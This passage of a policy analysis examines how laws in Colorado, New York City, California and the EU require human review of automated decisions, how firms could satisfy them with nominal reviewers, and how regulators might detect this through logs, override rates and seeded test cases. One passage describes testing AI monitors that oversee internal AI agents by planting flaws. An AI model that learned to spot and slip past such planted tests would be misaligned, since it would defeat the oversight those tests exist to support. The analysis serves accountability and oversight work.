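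An employer might reasonably accept that the Act covers those 77 rejections. It must then tell each applicant within 30 days what role the software played, and some may ask for a human review. The presumption probably won't get these applicants a careful human decision in advance, but it gives them the information and the right to ask for one afterwards. That is still more than they would get if the employer could end its duties with a signature.

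Firms could also try to avoid producing a score. The Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The word "solely" appears again here, this time limiting the exemption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, a law firm's guide to the August draft, calls the exemption a helpful carve-out for employers.

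A vendor could replace its 0–100 score with a one-paragraph summary of each applicant. A summary that mentions two employment gaps and leaves out a relevant qualification could influence a recruiter as much as a score of 40. Both August versions would have counted "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an output that can trigger the presumption, so a summary that describes an applicant as a weak communicator should be covered. A summary that contains only facts, but selects them badly, might not be covered, and the applicant would have difficulty finding out about the poor selection.

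### The ban on AI help in reviews

A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for "meaningful human review". According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. The employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review.

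The adopted rules also state that AI "may not assist" in the review, Staney reports. Without this ban, an employer could satisfy its duty by using a second program to check the first and having a human sign the result. The two programs might make the same mistakes, and the reviewer would have another machine's recommendation to defer to. The ban means the review takes human time, which makes it more expensive but also harder to reduce to a few seconds.

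The ban may be narrower than it sounds. The August draft reads "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review", where ADMT means automated decision-making technology. But the Act excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information, so under that wording, an employer could argue that its reviewer may read an AI-written summary of the file. The reviewer would then see only what the summary included.

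It also applies only to reviews that people request. A manager making the original decision can use AI freely, as long as the employer accepts the consequences for coverage.

If the ban makes a review more expensive, it strengthens the employer's argument for refusing one. Employers have to provide a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", and the August draft listed the marginal cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers among the factors to consider. The draft limited that argument by placing the burden of proof on the deployer, and by presuming a review to be reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing.

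Two examples in that draft show how much the required work could vary. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease over past violations, but the tenant has evidence that an investigation cleared them. Rechecking the software would be pointless because it never had that evidence, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence. In the other, a shop's software refuses someone a store credit card. The reviewer may stop after confirming that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold.

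The second kind of review is legitimate for a fair, simple threshold. It is also very close to what a nominal reviewer does, since it checks only that the machine applied its rule, not whether the result makes sense for this applicant. A firm that wanted to save money would have reason to claim that as many of its refusals as possible came from simple thresholds.

Nobody knows yet how employers will respond. A court order has put enforcement of the Act on hold, and even if the order were lifted, firms would have 60 days to fix a violation.

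### When employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when a law depends on firms' own judgement about their tools. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

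The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including by humans. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, an interview 40 percent and work experience 20 percent, the tool is outside the law. A tool is also outside the law if a recruiter treats its output as one consideration among many, or claims to do so.

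For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates, less than 5 percent in each case.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have concluded in good faith that a recruiter's judgement mattered more than the score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in violation. An employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to announce or justify that decision.

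The city's inspectors seem to have had similar trouble. They looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025).

The narrow definition also gives employers a reason not to admit how much they rely on software. An employer that publishes an audit reveals that it relies heavily on software, and the audit may show that the software favours one group. An employer that says its recruiters decide avoids both disclosures and the auditor's fee. It doesn't need to add a nominal reviewer to make this claim, because it already has recruiters.

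California's privacy regulations and SB 947 share this weakness, since both let firms judge first whether a human was sufficiently involved or whether software was the primary reason for a decision. Colorado's presumption partly fixes this. A firm can still decide that a score was trivial, but it has to keep evidence for that claim.

### Which wordings are cheapest to satisfy?

The table ranks the wordings by how cheaply a firm could satisfy or escape each one by using a reviewer who exercises no judgement. The order is based on an interpretation of the texts, since most of these laws are too new for there to be evidence about what firms do.

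| Wording, cheapest first | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| New York City: software doesn't outweigh every other criterion | A statement about weights; no extra reviewer |
| "Solely", read literally | A signature on each decision |
| AI Act: assigned oversight | One trained overseer with authority, for a whole system |
| SB 947: corroboration | A signature and a supporting document |
| California privacy rules: human involvement | Training, written authority, and some sign that the reviewer looked at other information |
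| UK and European case law: involvement that is more than symbolic | An account of the reviewers' role and qualifications that would convince a regulator or judge |
| Colorado: presumed influence | Evidence that the person deciding had enough time and independently reviewed substantial information |

The AI Act's low rank is the most debatable. The Act requires oversight to be effective, and a firm with one overseer for a million decisions would fail if a regulator seriously tested that requirement. The Act still ranks low because a firm can appoint an overseer, obtain a training certificate for them and give them written authority without anyone examining a decision.

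California's privacy rules and Colorado's rules use nearly the same test of whether the reviewer understood the matter, looked at other information and could have decided differently. They rank two places apart mainly because the burden of proof differs. In California, a regulator has to find a reason to doubt the firm's claim, whereas a Colorado employer that wants to stay outside the Act needs evidence from the start.

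That makes faking a review more expensive in Colorado, but not impossible. An employer that pays a reviewer to keep each file open for ten minutes so that the log looks right spends as much as a real review would cost, and might as well have one. A written explanation is much cheaper to fake, because a language model can produce a plausible, specific paragraph about a candidate's work samples in seconds. The ban on AI assistance doesn't cover the original decision, so an employer could attach such a paragraph to every rejection, and it would look like the notes of a manager who had read the file.

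## Do the rules survive lobbying, delay and weak enforcement?

A firm that fakes its human reviews has to keep faking them and risks a fine each time. It can avoid both if lawmakers narrow the rule, postpone it or leave nobody to enforce it. Employers in Bahrain similarly used protests to persuade the government to cut its planned levy on foreign workers by about four-fifths.

The hypothetical company that makes a million automated decisions a year would spend about $170,000 a year on nominal review and might still have to pay penalties. If a trade association with 100 such members spent $1 million lobbying lawmakers to delay the rule for a year, each member would contribute $10,000, or one cent per decision. If the campaign succeeded, each would legally save the $10 million that real review would have cost. The campaign would be a good investment even with a one in ten chance of success.

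Firms that intend to comply also have a reason to support delay if they doubt the regulator will catch competitors that cheat. Once the rule is in force, those competitors can undercut them. And some lobbying improves the law, because firms are often the first to notice that a rule is unworkable.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI act on 17 May 2024. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and let people appeal a harmful decision to a human where that was technically feasible. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 lawmakers delayed it to 30 June 2026.

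xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the act, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025.

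Colorado resisted only briefly. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as already sceptical of the act he was supposed to enforce. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that, according to a joint court filing, he did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides wanted.

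Lawmakers introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Proskauer. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the new Act left out. The Act kept notices, explanations and a right to human review on request, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

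The old Act required human review where it was technically feasible, a test almost any firm could have met, since a review takes only a person and a file. The new Act requires a review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", so a firm can now refuse one because of the cost. But the new Act also sets standards for the review, which the old one barely described, and this leaves firms less room to fake it.

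The new Act also has large exemptions. As amended by the Senate on 6 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they make employment decisions. The Act would therefore give no right to human review to a patient whose claim a doctor refused in 1.2 seconds, although other laws might help.

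The pressure continued after the concessions. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the act Colorado had repealed. Lenders also wanted the new bill narrowed. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), AFSA, a lenders' trade association, calls the bill far broader than California's privacy rules or the GDPR and complains that it doesn't exempt financial firms. However, the bill lets notices lenders already send under federal credit law count towards its requirements if they contain the same information.

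### The dispute over the presumption

In August Weiser's department offered two tests for deciding when software has influenced a decision, and by October it had chosen the one that business groups preferred. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objected to the presumption that a score influenced the decision if the reviewer saw it and decided in line with it. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, argued that this presumption "conflates correlation with causation".

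Frequent agreement between a reviewer and a program is weak evidence that the reviewer is copying it, and the evidence gets weaker as both become more accurate. Suppose each gives the right yes-or-no answer 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82 percent of cases even if the reviewer never sees the program's answer, because both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time. If each is right 99 percent of the time, they will agree in about 98 percent of cases, close to the 100 percent expected from a reviewer who copies every answer.

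Crenshaw's claim that the presumption weakens the incentive to use human review is less convincing, at least for large firms. In the earlier example, a firm that accepts that the law covers it, and gives a real review to the 1 percent of people who ask, pays about 10 cents per decision. Notices and record-keeping would add something, but hardly enough to make a firm spend $10 per decision on careful review just to avoid being covered. Firms that already review every case carefully must have other reasons, such as avoiding bad hires, which the presumption doesn't affect. It mainly reduces the incentive to hire a nominal reviewer at 17 cents a case. The Chamber's worry is more realistic for a small employer, which would spread the cost of notices and records over only a few dozen decisions a year.

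The Chamber asked the department to drop the condition that the decision match the output. Judging by Staney's account of the rules adopted on 19 November, the department did so, but this widened the presumption instead of narrowing it.

In a joint comment on the October draft, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed it as a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade their duties. EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The department chose the looser test, which gives their concern some support.

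A rule that catches fewer careful firms by mistake will usually miss more careless ones, unless the evidence about reviews improves. A firm caught by mistake has to send notices and perhaps repeat some reviews, whereas people who apply to a firm the rule misses may never learn that software played a part in the decision.

Technology firms, banks and others also complained about the tight schedule at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for twelve months after publication of the final rules or, failing that, a phased rollout starting with the most important duties, such as human review. Weiser's department kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

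Crenshaw complained that this promise doesn't bind anyone and gives firms nothing to plan around. A rejected applicant could also object, because a firm that lets its reviews decay through neglect has not cheated intentionally. Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

### What the court's pause allows

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December, but it may be later because Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. The attorney general cannot open an investigation or start enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

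The pause therefore protects firms from penalties for violations during it, even after it ends. If the court rules on 1 June 2027, the order would still bar the attorney general from pursuing a firm for using nominal reviewers from January until 15 June. The Act applies in the meantime, and some firms will obey it, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

The judge wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That was reasonable in April, when the old act had not taken effect and lawmakers were preparing to replace it. It will be less true from January, when job applicants and tenants gain rights that nobody can enforce for them. The Justice Department objected mainly to what it saw as ideological rules about discrimination. The new Act dropped the duty of care that led to that dispute, but the pause still protects firms that fake human review.

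Once the pause ends, a firm will normally have 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies it. The Colorado General Assembly's May bill lets the attorney general skip the notice if the firm violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. Without this exception, the cheapest plan would seem to be to use nominal reviewers until a notice arrived.

A firm that deliberately followed the cheapest plan would lose its right to cure if the attorney general could prove what it knew. An email ordering reviewers to approve everything would be enough proof. A firm that had never measured how long its reviews took would leave much less evidence, so the exception gives managers another reason not to measure them. The right to cure expires on 1 January 2030.

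### Delay in Europe and a veto in California

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to a delay. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

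The Commission had a respectable reason for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and firms that had to guess might have spent money on paperwork instead of useful oversight. But the delay may have permanent effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 could therefore keep selling it without ever meeting the oversight requirements, which it could not have done under the original timetable.

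California's lawmakers passed a smaller bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a larger one, Senate Bill 7, in October 2025. Senate Bill 7 would have restricted the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers and required employers to tell workers in advance about the systems they used. In his veto message, Newsom shared the concern about misuse but objected to notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he considered too broad.

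SB 947, the law he signed in 2026, still requires a human to corroborate the decision. But it drops the advance notice, and the bill lost its reference to an independent investigation before he signed it. Both provisions would have helped outsiders to check or trust the human's work.

It is reasonable to expect lobbying in general to weaken notices, records and definitions more than the promise of a human decision. That promise is hard to remove because few politicians want to vote for letting machines dismiss workers. The other provisions attract less public attention, and firms have more to gain from weakening them. Colorado is a partial exception, since its final rules added a requirement that reviewers have enough time.

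### Doubts about the instrument, and demand for it

Some officials with no obvious interest in cheaper compliance also doubt that human review should be so prominent. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. On this view, a bank would be accountable for the results of its lending software whether or not an employee had approved each loan.

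The evidence on rare errors gives this view some support. A bank that has to answer for its mistakes might do more good by testing its software thoroughly than by paying people to approve a million nearly perfect decisions. It would also have less reason to employ people who only sign off on decisions. But accountability works only if somebody discovers the mistakes, and a wrongly refused borrower may not know the bank made one. Firms that just want to stop paying reviewers can also quote the regulators' doubts without accepting the heavier responsibility meant to replace review.

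Political leaders still promise human control. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said Britain planned to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

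Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different problem from a clerk approving benefit refusals without reading them. A government can consistently want humans to control AI development while letting software decide who gets a credit card. Britain seems to be doing roughly this, since it relaxed its restrictions on fully automated decisions in February. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Such an agreement could make human oversight politically harder to abolish, but it would not fund inspections of that oversight.

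### Who would catch a nominal review?

Colorado's attorney general will enforce the new Act through the state's consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. At the maximum fine, a firm that saves $9.83 by faking a review would lose money on average if the attorney general proved and fined about one fake in 2,000. While enforcement is on hold, the chance of a fine is zero, so its size makes no difference.

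The May bill gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week, on top of its other consumer protection staff. At ten minutes per case, someone in that post could re-examine about 4,000 decisions a year. That might be enough for spot checks if each file showed whether its reviewer had read it.

Gathering proof is the slow part. In the lawsuit over its batch denials, Cigna alone had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. At a page a minute, the person in the new post would need more than 40 years to read them all, though lawyers search such documents rather than reading every page.

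The attorney general also has little data to start from, and no equivalent of the official registers that the Saudi labour ministry used. Colorado requires firms to keep compliance records for three years, but they don't have to submit them routinely. The bill's examples are software version numbers, lists of changes and records of steps taken to reduce harm. None of these would show how long a reviewer spent on a case, although a firm that wants to rebut the presumption has good reason to record that time.

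Enforcement elsewhere is not much further along:

| Law | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Act | Attorney general only | Starts in January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California's SB 947 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Starts in July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly national authorities | Start in December 2027 at the earliest |
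| New York City's hiring law | City officials | In force; inspectors missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities, and individuals in court | In force |

The first three laws have therefore produced no penalties for nominal review, and New York's law covers audits and notices rather than the quality of review. Most of what the public knows about nominal review in automated decisions comes from journalists and private lawsuits, such as those against Uber, Cigna and UnitedHealth. The clearest government action against nominal signatures is still the 2012 foreclosure settlement, which did not involve AI.

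Neither Colorado's Act nor SB 947 lets the people it protects sue under it. They can still bring claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination, but a worker whose only suspicion is that nobody read their file will have to persuade an official to investigate.

Colorado's attorney general must report to lawmakers each January from 2028 on the number of cases filed and completed, the cure periods offered and the firms that failed to use them. The required figures don't separate faked reviews from missing notices, so lawmakers may not be able to tell how many cases concerned nominal review. The reporting duty and the right to cure both expire at the start of 2030, which leaves time for two reports.

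## How can a regulator tell real review from a signature?

Colorado's budget assumes an official will have roughly two days a week for this job. That official needs evidence of review that is quick to check and expensive to fake. The costs below are for the hypothetical company that makes a million automated decisions a year. It can employ 90 people to review them properly, at $10 per decision, or two people to sign them all, at 17 cents per decision.

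### Time, caseload and training

Software can record at almost no cost when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided, but these logs mainly expose reviews that were impossibly short.

Lawmakers might therefore set a minimum time, such as five minutes per case. The firm would have to pay for those five minutes but would get no legal credit for longer reviews. A manager would assign each reviewer 96 cases per eight-hour day, and anyone who spent 40 minutes on a difficult one would fall behind. Review times would probably cluster just above five minutes, as Saudi salaries clustered just above the minimum for full quota credit. Firms that used to spend eight minutes might cut back too.

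The minimum would cost the company about $5 million a year, even if reviewers spent the time not reviewing anything. Waiting by itself also doesn't seem to make people much more careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate their tendency to miss things that rarely appear.

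Review times that cluster around one value would at least give an auditor a clue, because people who really read the files usually take longer on long ones than on short ones. If a three-page application and a 60-page one both took five minutes and ten seconds, the reviewer probably read neither properly. A firm could add random delays to its logs, but it would have to match them to the length and difficulty of each case, and an engineer who wrote that code could later testify about it.

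An average review time can hide rejections that got almost no review. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 10 applicants and two seconds on each of the other 77, the average is about 71 seconds. A regulator should ask for separate averages for people the firm accepted and people it turned down.

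A caseload limit is harder to fake than a minimum time because a regulator can check it without the firm's logs. Two full-time employees work about 3,700 hours a year, which leaves 13 seconds for each of a million decisions. Payroll and tax records show how many people the firm employs, much as insurance records did in Saudi Arabia. The firm could still claim that staff who do other work are reviewers. A strict limit would require the firm to employ 90 people, which could cost as much as real review, and compliance would show only that the reviewers had enough time.

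Because speed targets and bonuses can make even people with enough time hurry, an auditor should see these alongside reviewers' hours.

Although reviewers' training and authority are easy to document, they are hard to verify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes controls for software built with AI, suggests giving reviewers regular practice without the AI and measuring how many known faults they catch. Doing this for one day a year with 90 reviewers would cost about $43,000.

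To check whether reviewers have real authority, an auditor can look at what happened after they disagreed with the software. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. If managers reversed 30 of a reviewer's 40 overrides, the reviewer had little authority in practice, even if the job description granted it.

### Override rates

Firms can easily calculate an override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's output. A low rate may not prove that the reviewer is idle, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate isn't reviewing.

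A regulator needs many cases to tell a careful reviewer from one who reads nothing by counting overrides. Suppose the software is wrong once in 500 cases, and a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and never overrules a correct decision. This reviewer overrides one case in 625 on average. After 200 cases, there is a 73 percent chance that they have overridden nothing. That chance falls to 1 percent only after about 2,900 cases.

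If the software is wrong once in 20 cases, the same reviewer overrides 4 percent of its decisions and would go 200 cases without an override only about once in 3,500 times. A regulator therefore can't interpret an override rate without knowing the software's error rate. To measure the error rate, someone independent has to carefully examine a random sample of the software's decisions.

Requiring a minimum override rate would make matters worse. If the law set the minimum at 2 percent and the software was wrong in 0.2 percent of cases, a reviewer with 1,000 cases would have to override 20 decisions, at least 18 of them correct. The reviewer would probably choose cases where an override cost little money and nobody would complain. A lender could have its reviewers refuse some small loans the software had approved, and an insurer could have its reviewers approve a few $10 claims the software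 had denied.

Firms could also inflate the rate with trivial changes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and AI agents share, would record the original output, the changes, the reviewer's name, their reasons and the time. It would also label whether the reviewer refined the output or substituted a different decision. An auditor could then exclude minor edits, such as rewriting the first sentence of every refusal letter. But the label is optional, so the auditor would still have to check some of the changes directly.

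A low override rate is best used as a reason to investigate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted firms' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. Under this approach, reviewers who routinely agree can still use other evidence to show that they did the work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that high override rates don't necessarily show good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

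### Judgement first, written reasons and second reviews

A firm can ask reviewers to record their own judgement, with a timestamp, before it shows them the software's output. If they haven't already seen the output, it can't have influenced their answers. An auditor can also check whether reviewers agree with the software more often than independent judgement would explain. In the earlier example, where the reviewer and the software were each right 90 percent of the time, independent judgement produced 82 percent agreement. Agreement of 99 percent would suggest that the reviewer had seen the output on another screen, or that the two make nearly all the same mistakes.

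The easiest way to game this is to enter the most common answer every time. If the software approves 95 percent of applications, a reviewer who types "approve" without reading will match the software's decision 95 percent of the time. An auditor could spot this by checking whether the reviewer ever enters anything else.

Having reviewers judge every case before seeing the output would cost the company the full $10 million, while doing so for a random 2 percent of cases would cost about $200,000. But reviewers would recognize the sampled cases by the missing output and might read them with unusual care. The sample would therefore show more about how well they can judge than about how they usually work.

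Firms can also require written reasons for agreement as well as for overrides, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. If each explanation took two minutes, the requirement would add $2 million to the company's annual costs.

A reviewer's reasons prove little by themselves because a language model can write them, and even an honest explanation may describe a poor check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. Reasons are more convincing when they mention a fact from the file that is missing from the software's summary. An auditor could also pick a case from the previous day and ask the reviewer to explain it in person.

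A third procedure is to have someone else re-examine a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. This can reveal errors the reviewer missed, which an override rate doesn't show. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision or have a reason to protect the first reviewer. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Colorado's August draft similarly said that the reviewer of an appeal should, where feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate.

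Samples have to be large when errors are rare. With software that is wrong once in 500 cases, 1,000 cases where the first reviewer agreed with it contain about two errors if the reviewer read nothing and 0.4 if they caught 80 percent. A sample from either reviewer could easily contain no errors. With 10,000 cases, the expected numbers are 20 and 4, a clear difference. But re-examining that many would cost $100,000 and take one person most of a year, and the second reviewer would miss some errors too.

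Trials that measure both the benefit and the cost of these procedures in workplaces are hard to find. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search for the same rare target reduced the tendency to miss it and another in which it did not. They warn that using two searchers could be prohibitively expensive.

### Seeded test cases

Because errors are rare, a regulator can have seeded test cases placed in a reviewer's queue unannounced. Each contains a known error, such as a forged payslip that the software accepted. The result shows directly whether the reviewer catches errors of that kind.

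Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener has to spot it and then learns that it was a test. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an examination before they can resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the examiner knows.

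Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88 percent of the false threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent. These figures show that people can do well at a job where real threats almost never appear, but they don't prove that screeners would catch the same share of real weapons.

Seeding may also make reviewers more careful. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among L-shaped letters. The T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, the students found more Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant increase in false alarms. They also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

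Later experiments suggested that planting targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that it mainly helped people find targets like the planted ones. A reviewer who sees many forged payslips may get better at spotting them but not at spotting a misread address, so the planted errors need to vary.

That experiment also planted targets at a high rate. For students who received them one at a time, the share of trials with a target rose from one in ten to one in four. At the hypothetical company, each reviewer handles about 11,000 cases a year, including about 22 real errors if the software is wrong once in 500. Adding 50 seeded errors would raise the error rate to only about one in 155. That might not be enough to keep reviewers alert, but it would be enough to measure their performance.

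### What a score proves

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors. Out of 50 seeded errors, they should catch 40 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8. A score of 37 could easily be due to chance, but a score of 25 is more than five standard deviations below the average.

| Errors caught out of 50 | How often a reviewer who catches 80% would score this low or lower |
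|---|---|
| 34 | About 3 times in 100 |
| 31 | About once in 400 |
| 25 | About once in 500,000 |

If the reviewer has caught 80 percent of errors at least as hard as the seeded ones, a score of 25 is strong evidence of nominal review. One would expect that score from a capable reviewer who left three of every eight files unread. Someone who read every file badly could also get it, so the auditor should check the reviewer's times before accusing anyone of cheating.

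Five seeded errors are enough to expose a reviewer who reads nothing. A good reviewer, who catches 80 percent of errors, would miss all five only about once in 3,000 tests. Even Colorado's part-time official could therefore test a few dozen people a year. Small tests are much less informative about half-hearted review, because the same good reviewer would catch five or fewer of ten seeded errors about once in 30 tests.

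The test also needs correct cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 50 out of 50. An auditor should count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct decisions they overrule.

For all 90 reviewers, the company would need 4,500 seeded cases. Reading them would cost $45,000. If each case took an hour to build, at $60 an hour, the total would rise to $315,000, about 3 percent of the cost of real review. Reusing cases would be cheaper, but reviewers might warn one another about them.

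### Making the tests hard to spot

Even the test images used in airport screening can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images, and the ratings suggest that 34 percent of such images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the false weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with one added to a bag.

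*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing reviewers with harmless but materially wrong proposals, and blocking the actions before they have consequences, as any such test must. A fake loan application could be recognisable from an address that doesn't exist or a customer number outside the usual range. Reviewers who spotted these signs would pass the test without reading the rest of the file. The safest material is probably a real past error with the personal details changed.

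Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded errors probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A regulator can check for this by comparing test scores with the share of real errors that reviewers catch, using evidence such as appeals and second reviews. If reviewers catch 95 percent of seeded errors but miss most real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

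The firm could plant the test errors most easily, since it knows the work and controls the queue. But it wants high scores, so it could choose obvious errors, warn reviewers beforehand or send the tests to its best people. An outside auditor has less reason to do this and could build cases from the firm's records of past mistakes. Someone at the firm would still need to add them to the queue, and that person should not manage the reviewers.

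Regulators can also submit test cases from outside, such as fictitious job applications. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. This tests the whole process, including whether a case reaches a human. It suits recruitment better than lending, where identity checks would stop most fictitious applicants unless the lender helped.

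Testing the whole process matters most where people see only a small part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues, mostly from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate that human safety reviewers at leading AI companies see less than 0.01 percent of what the companies' internal AI agents do. Other AI systems monitor the rest. The researchers therefore propose placing flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. Apollo has tested the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

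The American experience with threat image projection shows that a testing programme can decay like the review it is supposed to check. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that almost 14 percent of airports reported no results in 2013, although they were supposed to report every month. Some had installed new X-ray machines on which the testing software didn't work, so officials had turned it off. The security agency had no process for checking that every airport had sent its results. According to GAO, the agency has since acted on the recommendation to collect complete data.

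Test results can also depend on who does the grading. On a separate annual examination for screeners, first-time pass rates fell in 2010 when the agency's own staff replaced an outside contractor as graders. Officials told GAO that the new graders were less flexible. Since outside examiners are not always stricter, a regulator should have a second person regrade some results.

On-screen tests also leave out much of a checkpoint's work. At a US House hearing in 2015, a speaker quoted an official finding that recent covert tests had exposed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. Similarly, a bank's reviewer might catch a seeded error, but the payment system might ignore the override.

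### Combining measures

A firm can fake any one of these measures more cheaply than it can review every case. Faking several at once is harder, because faking one often leaves evidence in another.

| How the firm fakes it | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Reviewers leave files open for ten minutes | They miss seeded errors |
| Reviewers override decisions at random | A second reviewer finds that the original decisions were correct |
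| A language model writes the reasons | Long explanations appear seconds after the reviewer opens the file |
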